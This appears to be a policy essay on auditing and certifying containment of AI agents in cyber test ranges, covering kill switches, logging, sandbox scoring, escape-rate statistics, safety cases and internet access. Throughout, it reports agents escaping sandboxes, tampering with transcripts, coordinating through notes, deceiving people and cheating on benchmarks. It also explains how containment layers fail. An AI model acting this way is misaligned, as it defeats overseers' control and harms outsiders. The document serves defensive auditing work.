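In September the monitoring worked, but the training run didn't end automatically after the alert, as it should have. It continued for about two and a half hours, until somebody stopped it by hand. An auditor who tested only how quickly the monitor raised the alarm would have given the environment a good rating.

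*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's response, a central system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identifier. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which then rejects all further requests from that job. The job can still receive output for up to 35 seconds after the instruction, because the system stores the results of recent checks to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room becomes unavailable, no job gets any output.

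An auditor could check this by ordering a stop during a run and measuring how long output continues, then taking Control Room offline and confirming that requests fail. OpenAI put the control where models generate output because its research jobs are decentralised and change often, which makes them a bad place for a critical protection. That placement also gives the auditor far fewer routes through the software to examine.

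A program that the model has started, such as a script scanning outside computers, could keep running after the model's output stops. The auditor should therefore also record when the last packet leaves the environment, and check that operators can cut the network connection as well as stop the model. The Australian guidance covers both, as it calls for operators to be able to isolate systems or stop testing.

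This kind of stop also cannot halt a model that runs elsewhere. The American agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or use a model without being monitored. In September the OpenAI agent was already getting help from an outside chatbot, over which Control Room would have no power.

### Logs

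Records are useful after an incident only if they are complete and the agent cannot change them. Agents can alter transcripts, as some did in July, so the auditor should compare the transcripts with a network record that the agents cannot reach. Any connection in the network record without a matching command in the transcript needs an explanation. The auditor can also generate a series of known events, then try to delete the records of them using administrator rights inside the sandbox.

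Two of the American practices can conflict. Single-use infrastructure limits what one run can leave behind for the next, but the agencies also want operators to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them. If the tester destroys each machine as soon as a run ends, there may be nothing left to investigate three months later, which is about how long Anthropic's first three cases went unnoticed. To satisfy both practices, a tester could save an inactive copy of each machine before deleting it. An auditor would then pick an old run at random and ask the tester to reconstruct what happened.

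Good logs cannot replace the other layers. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

### How much of the guidance an auditor could use

The American practices already recommend that organisations work with independent external auditors to assess their control, monitoring and incident-detection arrangements. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The word "implicit" matters because AISI's agents in July had no written rules for the open internet, so a definition limited to written rules might have excluded what they did. But two auditors could easily disagree about what is significant or implicit.

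Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that monitors, logging, egress allowlists, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work. This is the most testable practice because each layer either works or doesn't. A requirement to limit access to what the task needs is much harder to audit, since the tester decides what the task needs.

*Securing AI testing environments* is a closer fit for cyber evaluations. It defines a testing harness as including the controls, tools, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure around the agent. An auditor could use that definition to set the scope of the audit, which would have included OpenAI's package server. The guidance also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so a tester could not answer a finding about an open connection by pointing to an instruction in the prompt. An earlier, more general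 list from ASD (2026) on adopting AI agents also advises organisations to validate third-party tools and dependencies before deployment.

Neither document is a certification scheme, and AISI's own programme is at an earlier stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI proposes to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It is not seeking to impose requirements. Irregular has promised an open white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access during pre-release tests. The paper could be valuable, but auditors can't apply it until it is published.

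The closest thing to a scoring system is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published outside government in March 2026. The chief executive of the software company Coder describes it in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers, from isolation of the computer to logging, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement, and 1 means a program can ignore the control. At 2, software enforces the control, but an operator could reconfigure it. At 3, the kernel enforces it irreversibly. At 4, the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a machine has no network device. The project also supplies a program that probes a real sandbox to check its scores.

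This is a big improvement on the word "sandboxed", but the pass marks look too low for a cyber range. The taxonomy treats data theft as addressed if the file system, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The Coder executive estimates from public information that OpenAI's network boundary in July was a 2, and its credentials a 0 or 1. The environment would have failed on credentials. But if OpenAI had raised only that score to 2, and the file system had also scored a 2, the environment would have passed with the same network boundary the agents broke through.

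The taxonomy's method for combining products is also risky, because it takes the highest score at each layer. That makes sense when an agent has to get through one barrier after another, but when there are two separate ways out, containment depends on the weaker barrier. For example, OpenAI's containers had no direct route to the internet, which deserves a high score, but the agents got out through the package server.

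The taxonomy has gaps that its reviewer acknowledges. Nearly all the scores in its dataset come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. It also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its logging score doesn't account for how quickly an anomaly reaches a human, so OpenAI's failed stop in September would not have lowered its score.

### From guidance to a certifiable standard

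A certifiable standard needs requirements that an environment can fail. The table illustrates such requirements by adding invented thresholds to some of the existing guidance.

| Guidance | Requirement that an auditor could pass or fail |
|---|---|
| Limit network access through a strict allowlist (US) | Requests to unlisted destinations, including DNS lookups, fail from every machine in the environment |
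| Use short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke (Australia) | Every credential expires when the run ends and stops working within 60 seconds of revocation |
| Test emergency shutdown procedures (Australia) | In ten unannounced drills, model output and outgoing traffic both stop within 60 seconds |
| Have humans and AI systems attack the controls (US) | Groups of the most capable model due for testing attack a copy for at least as long as the longest planned run |
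| Have a shutdown policy for monitor outages (US) | The run halts without human action when the auditor disables the monitor |
| Validate controls before restarting agents (US) | A failed pre-flight check blocks the run automatically |

The numbers would be hard to justify. Sixty seconds may be quick enough to interrupt an agent that is slowly pressing a software maintainer to accept bad code, but far too slow for one that already holds working credentials for a company's database. A standard could set the limit according to what the model can do and which safeguards are off, but somebody would first have to measure how much damage a given model can do in a minute. Without such measurements, a standards committee would probably settle on whatever its members' systems already achieve.

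The standard also has to specify the attacker. A sandbox that resists one GPT-5.6 Sol agent for an hour has passed a very different test from one that resists a large group of GPT-6.2 Astra agents for a week. OpenAI is right to use teams of its strongest models to attack its environment continuously, and Clubic reports that the company now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run. Outside auditors would need the same models, token allowance and knowledge of the system to get comparable results.

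The standard also needs an expiry rule. It would be sensible for an audit result to lapse when the configuration changes in a way that matters, or when the tester wants to run a stronger model. A one-year certificate makes little sense when the tester reconfigures the environment every few days and a new model can be much better at breaking out than the one the auditor used. The standard would have to define both triggers, and people will argue about which configuration changes matter, since a single wrong setting let a model use DNS in September.

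### Auditing one claim

In a hypothetical case, a testing company has built a range of 40 machines that imitates a freight business. It plans to run a frontier model there with the cyber classifier off and no internet access, and it tells the auditor, "No agent can send traffic outside this range."

The auditor starts with the wording of the containment claim. "Agent" has to include any program that the model starts on any of the 40 machines, because the model's task is to take those machines over. "Traffic" includes DNS lookups and anything that another system passes on at the agent's request. "Outside" includes the company's own office network and any other test running at the same time. "Can" has to cover what an agent could do with administrator rights.

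Read this way, the claim is false by design, because the testing software sits outside the range and has to read the results, so some data always leaves. The monitoring system also receives a copy of the network traffic. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's environment likewise needs some outside connections to operate and monitor the experiments. The auditor lists the results and monitoring channels as exceptions and writes a narrower claim for each. For instance, the monitoring system must accept data from the range without opening any connection on an agent's behalf.

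Next, the auditor compares the company's network diagram with traffic recorded at the edge of the range during a harmless trial run. The diagram shows two connections, but the recording shows three. The third comes from a clock-setting service in the standard software on every machine, and nobody had thought of it as a connection. The company replaces it with a clock inside the range.

The auditor then sets up a server on the internet and sends it a message from an ordinary office computer to confirm that it can receive traffic. Next, the auditor tries to reach the server from each of the 40 machines, by name and by numerical address, using several kinds of traffic. Thirty-nine machines fail to get anything out. The fortieth, a mail server that an engineer rebuilt after the design review, sends DNS lookups to a public resolver. The company corrects the setting, and the auditor repeats the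 test on all 40 machines because the correction may have changed something else.

After testing the settings, the auditor tests the barriers on a copy of the range, which runs on separate hardware with a simulated internet behind it and no real credentials. The American agencies' condition for attacks by AI systems is that out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems. In the copy, the auditor disables each of the two network blocks in turn. The auditor also takes over the local package server, on the assumption that a capable enough model will eventually do so, and looks for a way out from there.

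Groups of agents then attack the copy for several days, because a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took longer than an afternoon. The auditor gives the agents the configuration files and the source code, as OpenAI did in its own exercises. Real agents would have to discover much of this themselves, but they would also have many more runs to do it in.

The fictional names need a separate check. The range contains the freight company's name and domain, its customers, its software suppliers and its staff's email addresses. The auditor searches domain registrations, company registers and public software registries for each of these and for close variants. Irregular reports that in one of its runs, a model strayed to a different site with a somewhat similar name and picked up publicly posted credentials.

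A clean search result can quickly go out of date because people register new domains all the time. Irregular concluded that testers need to recheck names before each run. In the invented case, the search becomes part of the pre-flight check, and a new match blocks the run until staff have changed the name. The company could also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, but a model might then realise it is in a test and behave differently. AISI raises this problem about any clue in the environment.

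Buying the domain may be the better solution. The freight company's name then looks ordinary, no stranger can own it, and the testers can point it at a server that raises an alarm whenever anything connects. If the network blocks fail and an agent looks for its target on the real internet, it reaches the testers' server first. This reduces the chance that a stranger is harmed by the mistake, but it doesn't help with close variants of the name or make the claim about traffic any truer.

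The auditor's finding is narrower than the company's original claim. The auditor reports that on a given date, in one recorded configuration and with two listed exceptions, no test moved traffic out of the range, and names the models used and the time they had. The company stores a digital fingerprint of the configuration files, and the pre-flight check compares it with the current files before every run. If the fingerprints differ, the run waits until someone examines the change. An evaluator with deadlines as short as Irregular's could not repeat the whole audit for every run, but it could repeat this comparison, the connection tests from all 40 machines and the search for names.

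## Can anyone certify that containment will hold?

In the invented freight-company case, the auditor's finding covered one configuration on one date. What the auditor is willing to sign mostly determines how far the developer supplying the model, or the official who must approve the test, could rely on a certificate based on that finding.

### Three statements an auditor could sign

The most modest certificate confirms that the controls are present. For example, an auditor might certify that on 3 March both network blocks were on and none of the 40 machines could reach an outside address. The auditor can observe this directly, which leaves little room for dispute about that day, but the certificate quickly goes out of date.

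A more ambitious certificate states that the controls resisted a defined attack. The auditor might report that 50 agents running a named model, with administrator rights and the source code, attacked a copy of the range for five days and moved nothing out of it. An experiment can support this too, if the auditor records the model, the token allowance, the time and the access the agents started with. Readers still have to judge how well the result predicts whether the controls will hold in future.

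The strongest certificate would guarantee that no escape will occur. Testing cannot support that guarantee, because it would have to cover agents nobody has run and attacks nobody has thought of. Disconnecting the test range from all other systems comes closest to providing it, but the testers still need a way to get their results out.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that OpenAI should do reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) only if it can guarantee no interference with other people's infrastructure. If that is hard to guarantee, Heelan considers it the developer's problem. The same argument applies to cyber tests. It seems right to place the responsibility on the developer, but requiring auditors to certify such a guarantee would either stop the tests or encourage auditors to sign claims they can't know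 to be true.

In reply, thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did pay, but sees unbounded damage very differently. Applying that test requires an estimate of how often escapes happen, so the guarantee becomes a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than one run in 10,000 will end in an escape".

### How many clean runs a rate needs

Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of an escape, and that runs don't affect one another. One run stays clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* runs stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one escape is therefore:

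1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, an auditor who observes 5,000 runs has about a 39% chance of seeing the problem. To have a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 30,000 runs, which brings (1 − *p*)^*n* down to 0.05. These figures are realistic for Irregular, given the number of simulations it runs and its reported incident rate.

The same equation also gives the highest rate that a clean record does not rule out. By convention, the auditor rejects any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper 95% bound is about 3/*n*.

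| Clean runs | Chance that this many runs would have revealed a 1-in-10,000 escape rate | Highest escape rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 333 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 1 in 1,667 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

Even after the 30,000 clean runs in the last row, an escape rate of 1 in 10,000 is still possible. At that rate, the next 5,000 runs have a 39% chance of at least one escape. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor would have to show that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 clean runs. In general, meeting the 5% target takes roughly 60 times as many clean runs as the testers plan to carry out.

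A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy costs $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and 300,000 would cost about $50 million. Shorter runs are cheaper, but they would have missed most of Irregular's incidents, which usually happened late in a simulation.

People who assess other critical software have found the same limit. Butler and Finelli at NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. Littlewood found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

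This limit applies to things that agents do rarely, not to faults that are always present. An auditor can find an open connection in a sandbox with a single attempt to use it, provided they try the right path. An auditor can therefore establish in a day that a known path is closed, but might not be able to establish a low escape rate in a year.

### Why the bound is weaker in practice

The calculation assumes runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents in July left notes for one another. Suppose 30,000 agents work in groups of 100 and share everything they learn within their group, so each group either escapes together or not at all. The auditor then has 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 per group.

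It also assumes that every run has the same settings, which Irregular's runs often don't. If an auditor spreads 10,000 clean runs evenly over 100 configurations, each configuration gets only 100 runs and could still have an escape rate of 3%.

The auditor also has to notice any escapes. If the monitor catches only half of them, the auditor needs about 60,000 runs to have the same 95% chance of detecting one. Some of the 2026 escapes went unnoticed for months, so a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of containment than a lack of escapes would be.

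Containment is hardest to certify for stronger models because they can change what happens in a run. OpenAI reports that when earlier models hit the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model, built to work for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Because the earlier models gave up at those limits, even thousands of clean runs with them would have provided little evidence that the sandbox could contain a model that kept trying.

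Researchers have found a partial way around the need for huge samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An auditor could try something similar with escape attempts, using a few hundred scenarios to forecast a few hundred thousand. However, they tested the method on behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, so somebody would still have to check that it works for escapes. A forecast for one model in one environment also wouldn't carry over to a much stronger model.

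Auditors could learn more from each run by counting escape attempts. thezvi wants OpenAI to treat even a blocked attempt as a misalignment incident, and there is a statistical reason to agree. An auditor learns almost nothing about the barrier from 5,000 runs in which no agent tried to escape. If agents made 200 separate attempts and the barrier stopped all of them, the auditor can put an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that a similar attempt succeeds.

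### Multiplying the layers

Several layers of containment could reduce the number of test attacks an auditor needs, if the layers fail independently. Suppose an environment has two network blocks, and each lets through 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through both. Showing that a block fails no more than 1% of the time takes about 300 attacks, all of which it must stop, so the auditor could test the two blocks separately with about 600 attacks instead of testing them together with about 30,000.

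Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the blocks fail independently. If one administrator account controls both blocks, and agents take over that account in 1 run out of 1,000, the combined failure rate is about ten times the multiplied figure. An auditor running 600 attacks would miss that weakness slightly more often than not. Butler and Finelli criticise the same assumption in redundant software, where engineers run separately written versions of a program and expect them not to fail together.

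Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a simulation of layered containment after the Hugging Face attack. In their model, an outsider is harmed only if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut, escapes, finds usable access, keeps that access for long enough, and avoids detection, in that order. With weak controls at every layer, 2.5% of simulated runs ended in an incident. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.9%, strong monitoring alone to 1.1%, and strong controls at every layer to 0.3%.

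Ozer and colleagues make clear that all the inputs are assumptions, so these percentages are not forecasts. The layered environment also came out best in all 300 trials in which they changed every coefficient by up to 25%. That is a useful check on the arithmetic, but the model's structure nearly guarantees the result, because strengthening any stage lowers the product of the five probabilities. The model also draws the strength of each control separately, so it leaves out weaknesses that affect several controls at once, such as the shared administrator account. The real benefit of layering could therefore be much smaller than the model suggests.

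### When the model attacks better than the auditor

These calculations treat escapes as random, but an agent chooses its attacks and can learn from the ones that fail. In evaluations, frontier models have already broken out of some kinds of sandbox. A human auditor who spends a week working through a checklist could easily miss a flaw that the model under test would find.

One way to test containment is to have models of equal strength attack it. OpenAI set out guidelines on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the part on containment, which recommends using checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from frontier training runs to attack sandboxes, the infrastructure that hosts them, and every service the model could interact with during training, such as an internet cache.

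The auditor has to run the new model in a sandbox to find out whether a sandbox can hold it, which is circular. The guidelines make these attacks subject to a safety analysis, which could address the problem by having the auditor run the model first on a disconnected copy of the range and use the results to decide whether the ordinary range is good enough.

Attacking agents as strong as the model being contained also need to try as hard as it would. A model that recognises the audit might hold back, and an auditor might lack the skill to draw out its full ability. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models notice they are being tested and change their behaviour. An auditor could also plant a few known weaknesses in the copy. If the attacking agents miss those, their failure to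 find others is very little evidence that none exist.

The auditor has one big advantage over the agents. An audit can start from a layer that has already failed, as when the freight-company auditor took over the package server, so the auditor can judge the outer layers without first finding a way through the inner ones. Those outer layers should be as simple as possible, because a stronger model has far more to discover in a complicated package server than in a missing network cable.

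A containment certificate would not be permanent. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but warns that this may change as models get stronger. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

### When a certificate should lapse

OpenAI set a useful precedent in August 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended its monitoring requirements to every use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the strictest security controls applied to Astra and other cyber-related work, and a significant number of workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to upgraded environments.

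On 7 August, OpenAI changed its estimate of what Astra could do. A certificate that lapsed only when the testers brought in a new model would have stayed valid, so the expiry rule must cover new information about an old model too. Following this rule will also be slow and laborious, since Help Net Security describes substantial engineering work and significant delays to OpenAI's research.

A newly discovered flaw should have the same effect. 卜 reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a problem that could invalidate the safety documentation, such as a new vulnerability, must trigger a plan for pausing all affected training runs. Similarly, a newly published flaw in an environment's virtual machines could suspend its certificate until staff had fixed it and an auditor had repeated the relevant tests.

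An escape is the clearest reason to suspend a certificate. After the escape in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI made that decision itself. Under a certification scheme, the auditor could insist on seeing the repair before reinstating the certificate.

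The parts of a certificate would go out of date at different speeds. Automatic checks can confirm before every run that the controls are present, with almost no effort. The result of an attack applies only to models no stronger than the attacker, and attackers improve quickly. Given the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, a certificate based on attacks by Sol in July would have been almost worthless for Astra in September.

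"Stronger" is hard to define, because the same model can do more with a larger token allowance or in a larger group. A cautious rule would treat every new model, and every increase in tokens or group size, as stronger until tests showed otherwise. Testers would complain about the amount of retesting, with some reason, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out only about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. One compromise would be to repeat only the attacks when the model changes, and the full audit when the environment changes. A fixed end date would also help, because some changes to an environment go unnoticed.

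### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A list of controls, the results of an attack and a record of clean runs are not enough unless somebody explains why, together, they make a particular test acceptable. Engineers in other dangerous industries give this explanation in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

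*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to build a safety case for cyber risk. The writer of the case starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. The writer must also state the assumption behind each split as a claim, for instance that the narrower claims cover everything that matters. The writer also lists "defeaters", or reasons the evidence might fail to support a claim.

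The template by Goemans and colleagues is for arguing that a model is too weak to cause serious cyber harm even without safeguards. Nobody could argue that about GPT-6.2 Astra, so a case for containment has to rest on what they call a control argument, which is that the model is dangerous but the safeguards prevent the harm.

In its September guidelines, OpenAI says it believes structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The documentation covers containment, monitoring and the training of the model's behaviour. According to 卜, another team member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the people responsible for the training have to respond. Auditors get enough access to check whether the claims are true. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing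 safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, so a cyber evaluation of a finished model would need its own safety case. For the invented freight-company range, the top claim might be: "Running this model on this range up to 500 times before 1 June, with the cyber classifier off and no internet access, poses an acceptably low risk to anyone outside." The table sketches the claims that would support this one.

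| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The range in use matches the one the auditor examined | Fingerprint comparison before every run | The fingerprint leaves out a shared service that somebody has changed |
| Agents with full control of all 40 machines cannot send traffic out, apart from the two listed exceptions | Connection tests, and attacks on a copy by groups of the same model | The copy differs from the range, or the attacking agents held back |
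| If one network block fails, the other still holds | Attacks with each block switched off in turn | One administrator account controls both blocks |
| If traffic gets out, staff can stop the run before it does serious harm | Unannounced drills | The agent needs less time to do harm than staff need to react |
| An agent that gets out has little to work with | A search for real credentials and for real companies with matching names | Somebody registers a matching domain during the test |
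| These claims cover every serious route to harm | A dissent report by someone who did not design the range | There is a route that nobody thought of |

The case sets out the evidence so that people can dispute it. For example, a reader who doubts the drills can see that without them the top claim would depend much more heavily on the network blocks. The structure also makes expiry easier to manage, because a new model weakens the claims that depend on attack results but does not affect the fingerprint comparison.

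The last row is the weakest. thezvi worries about OpenAI's practice of enumerating risks. He would like OpenAI to follow all the guidelines, but doubts that doing so would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their template could be false, which would invalidate the conclusion.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold, "acceptably low", even though it is vague, because evaluation results can't yet be connected reliably to a numerical one. Containment audits face the same problem. To support a claim that the risk of escape is 1 in 100,000 per run, an auditor would need about 300,000 independent runs without an escape.

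### False assurance and ordinary faults

Critics of certification can argue that people will read "certified" as a guarantee, whatever the small print says. A manager might approve a riskier test because the environment has a certificate, or the person on call might assume an alert is false. In August, for example, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and attacked them to find weaknesses. The escape through a faulty DNS setting happened on 20 September. The testers may never have attacked that environment, they may have missed the setting, or somebody may have changed it afterwards. In any of these cases, a general certificate issued in August would have given people unwarranted confidence.

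Supporters of a narrow certificate can cite the same example. Connection tests before each run would very probably have caught the DNS fault and the accidental connection in Irregular's environments. Both were ordinary mistakes, and together they account for a large share of what went wrong in 2026. The rare failures that no auditor can rule out would exist with or without a certificate.

The supporters have the better argument as long as the certificate doesn't lead people to take more risks. Suppose an audit halves the rate of escapes per test, but the developer feels safe enough to run three times as many dangerous tests. The expected number of escapes then rises by 50%. To avoid this, a certificate should be necessary for starting a test but never sufficient, and it should not excuse anyone from monitoring the runs or keeping the outer layers of containment in place.

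Better wording would also help. Auditors could leave out words such as "secure" and "contained" and put the date, model, configuration and exceptions at the top. They could also state the statistical bound, for example "no escapes in 600 runs, so a rate of up to 1 in 200 remains possible", which readers are unlikely to mistake for a guarantee.

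## When does a cyber test need the live internet?

An audit can do little about an internet connection that testers open on purpose, so their reasons for opening it need as much scrutiny as the sandbox does.

The basic argument for internet access is that real attackers have it. They download tools, look up newly published flaws and read about the people and software they are targeting. A model tested offline may fail at a task it could easily do for an attacker who is online, and the developer may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

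UK AISI gave this reason for connecting its cyber ranges in July. Irregular likewise considers controlled internet access "at times critical", because threat scenarios are less realistic without it. The practice is older than the 2026 tests. In Meta's instructions for one of its cyber ranges, the attacking machine has internet access so that the agent can download tools, and the target has an outbound connection for downloading files and sending out the data the agent steals.

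The argument is stronger for some parts of an attack than for others. In the Irregular scenario that went wrong, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company, starting with reconnaissance on the company's assets. The company was fictional, so the real internet could contain nothing useful about it, except by accident, even though reconnaissance sounds like the step that most needs the internet. A realistic version needs an invented web presence for the company, which testers can host offline.

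### How much does an offline test understate?

Neither Irregular nor UK AISI reports a measured difference between online and offline results, so the effect could be large or close to zero. Irregular asserts that offline testing loses fidelity but gives no figure. AISI's July evaluation compared an old range with a new one, and both had internet access.

Zero Energy offers some indirect evidence, because AISI ran it offline and both Astra models still solved it every time. The agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with many attack tools, and according to Help Net Security they also built or repaired tools. For the strongest models, that weakens the argument about downloads. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and might have done better with a connection. For example, the range's software only had security updates from before September 2026, so an online agent could have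 looked up flaws that vendors had fixed since then.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats success on a task as conclusive evidence that a system has at least the capability it demonstrated. An offline success therefore shows that the model can do the task, but an offline failure could mean either that the model was too weak or that it lacked something the internet would have provided.

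AISI could measure the difference without another live test by rerunning the July ranges with the same models and the connection off. It would have to discard the July runs with faulty prompts, and the sample would be small. Testers need about 93 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Mythos 5, the model AISI tested most in July, had 43 runs across two ranges. The comparison would therefore reveal only a big effect, which is the kind that could justify a connection.

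### Harm to strangers and spoiled scores

AISI's July incident showed what agents may do to outsiders when they have an open internet connection. In a less dramatic part of the incident, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network providers and used a public tunnelling service to expose a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup didn't work, and AISI concluded that the task required none of this. So the connection added risk without helping the model show the capability AISI wanted to measure.

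AI agents have also caused harm outside cyber tests. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes agents that had to find resources on the internet. They exploited software flaws, got past paywalls and affected US government websites. One sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. If agents do this when their task is to look things up, testers should expect worse from agents told to attack something.

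An open connection can also make the score unreliable, as it did when Kimi K3 downloaded benchmark answers from GitHub. Material left online by earlier runs causes a similar problem. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so its run was no longer independent of the earlier one.

Models try to cheat often enough for this to matter. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal, so these figures cover much more than finding answers online. But an internet connection gives a model inclined to cheat many more ways to do it.

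Real attackers look up published exploits for known flaws, which is an argument for live testing. But a model with internet access could also find a published solution to the exercise, which has no equivalent in an attack on a real network. Testers then have to read transcripts afterwards to separate the two, whereas in an offline test they can decide beforehand what material to give the model.

### Who has withdrawn access

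AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after July and made tighter internet controls a condition of resuming them. These tests, in which agents had instructions to attack, were the only AISI evaluations not already using fine-grained network controls.

OpenAI has taken frontier training and most of its evaluations offline. Anthropic has gone further in one respect. UA.News reports that the company cut live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents until it is confident it can control and track those agents. It is dropping some of those evaluations and moving others offline.

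These decisions are some evidence that testers can manage without the open internet, though weaker than it looks. The organisations withdrew access because they had lost confidence in their controls, and they may have accepted less informative tests as a result. None of them has claimed that its offline results are as good as those from tests with internet access.

### What could replace a live connection

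The simplest substitute for the live internet is a local copy of the tools. Testers can use the logs of earlier connected runs to list what the agents downloaded for legitimate purposes, then put those packages on a server inside the range. This preserves nearly everything AISI says it wanted the connection for in July. The copy will lack anything the testers didn't think to include, and a stronger model may need tools that no earlier model used. Adding a missing package and repeating the run is tedious but harmless.

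If an agent needs the web only for research, testers can give it a recording of part of the web. The recording might include technical documentation, vulnerability databases and discussion forums, with the benchmark's solutions removed. Every model then gets the same information, so scores are easier to compare. The recording goes out of date, but staff can refresh it between runs. A bigger limitation is that the agent can only read the pages. It can't open an account, post a question or wait for a reply.

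A supervised gateway between the sandbox and the internet gives the model access to live information. It forwards requests that meet its rules and holds the others for a person to review. But even a request to read a page sends data out. Anthropic's agents used URL-shortening services to pass information around restrictions, and a gateway that only blocked uploads could let that through.

Human review is also slow. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 requests during a 15-hour run, about the median length for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request, reviewing the run takes nearly 17 hours, and most reviewers would be approving requests by reflex long before the end. A gateway makes sense for a test that needs a few dozen live lookups, but for anything more it either slows the model down or becomes an ordinary allowlist.

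Testers could also find a real organisation that agrees to be attacked. This preserves features that simulations tend to leave out, such as old systems nobody has tidied up, staff at work, and cloud services. Help Net Security quotes AISI's remark that a network with no cloud services, like Zero Energy, "is unusual today". The testers don't need the open internet, because a private link to the organisation is enough.

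But the organisation can only consent for itself. Its cloud provider, customers and suppliers haven't agreed to the test, and an agent that takes over an employee's email account can write to all of them. A company that understood this would probably offer a copy of its systems instead, which would move the test back inside a range, though a much more realistic one.

Some cyber tests need a real product but not the live internet. Irregular already tests models on off-the-shelf software and hardware, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. Testers can demonstrate such an attack on their own copy of the browser, but the test leaves out the organisation that would be using it, including anyone who might notice the attack.

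That last omission may matter more than the missing internet. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's smaller network-attack challenges but only 52% on those that test evasion, barely above the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy had no human defenders either, and the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. A company could lend its security staff for a week to defend an offline range. They would be more alert than usual because they would know an attack was coming, but testers could reduce that effect by including days without attacks.

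### Simulating the outside world

None of these substitutes can test for one of the most worrying behaviours found in July, when an agent deceived real people. A recorded web contains no real people for an agent to deceive. AISI found a way to study this behaviour by having language models simulate the outside world.

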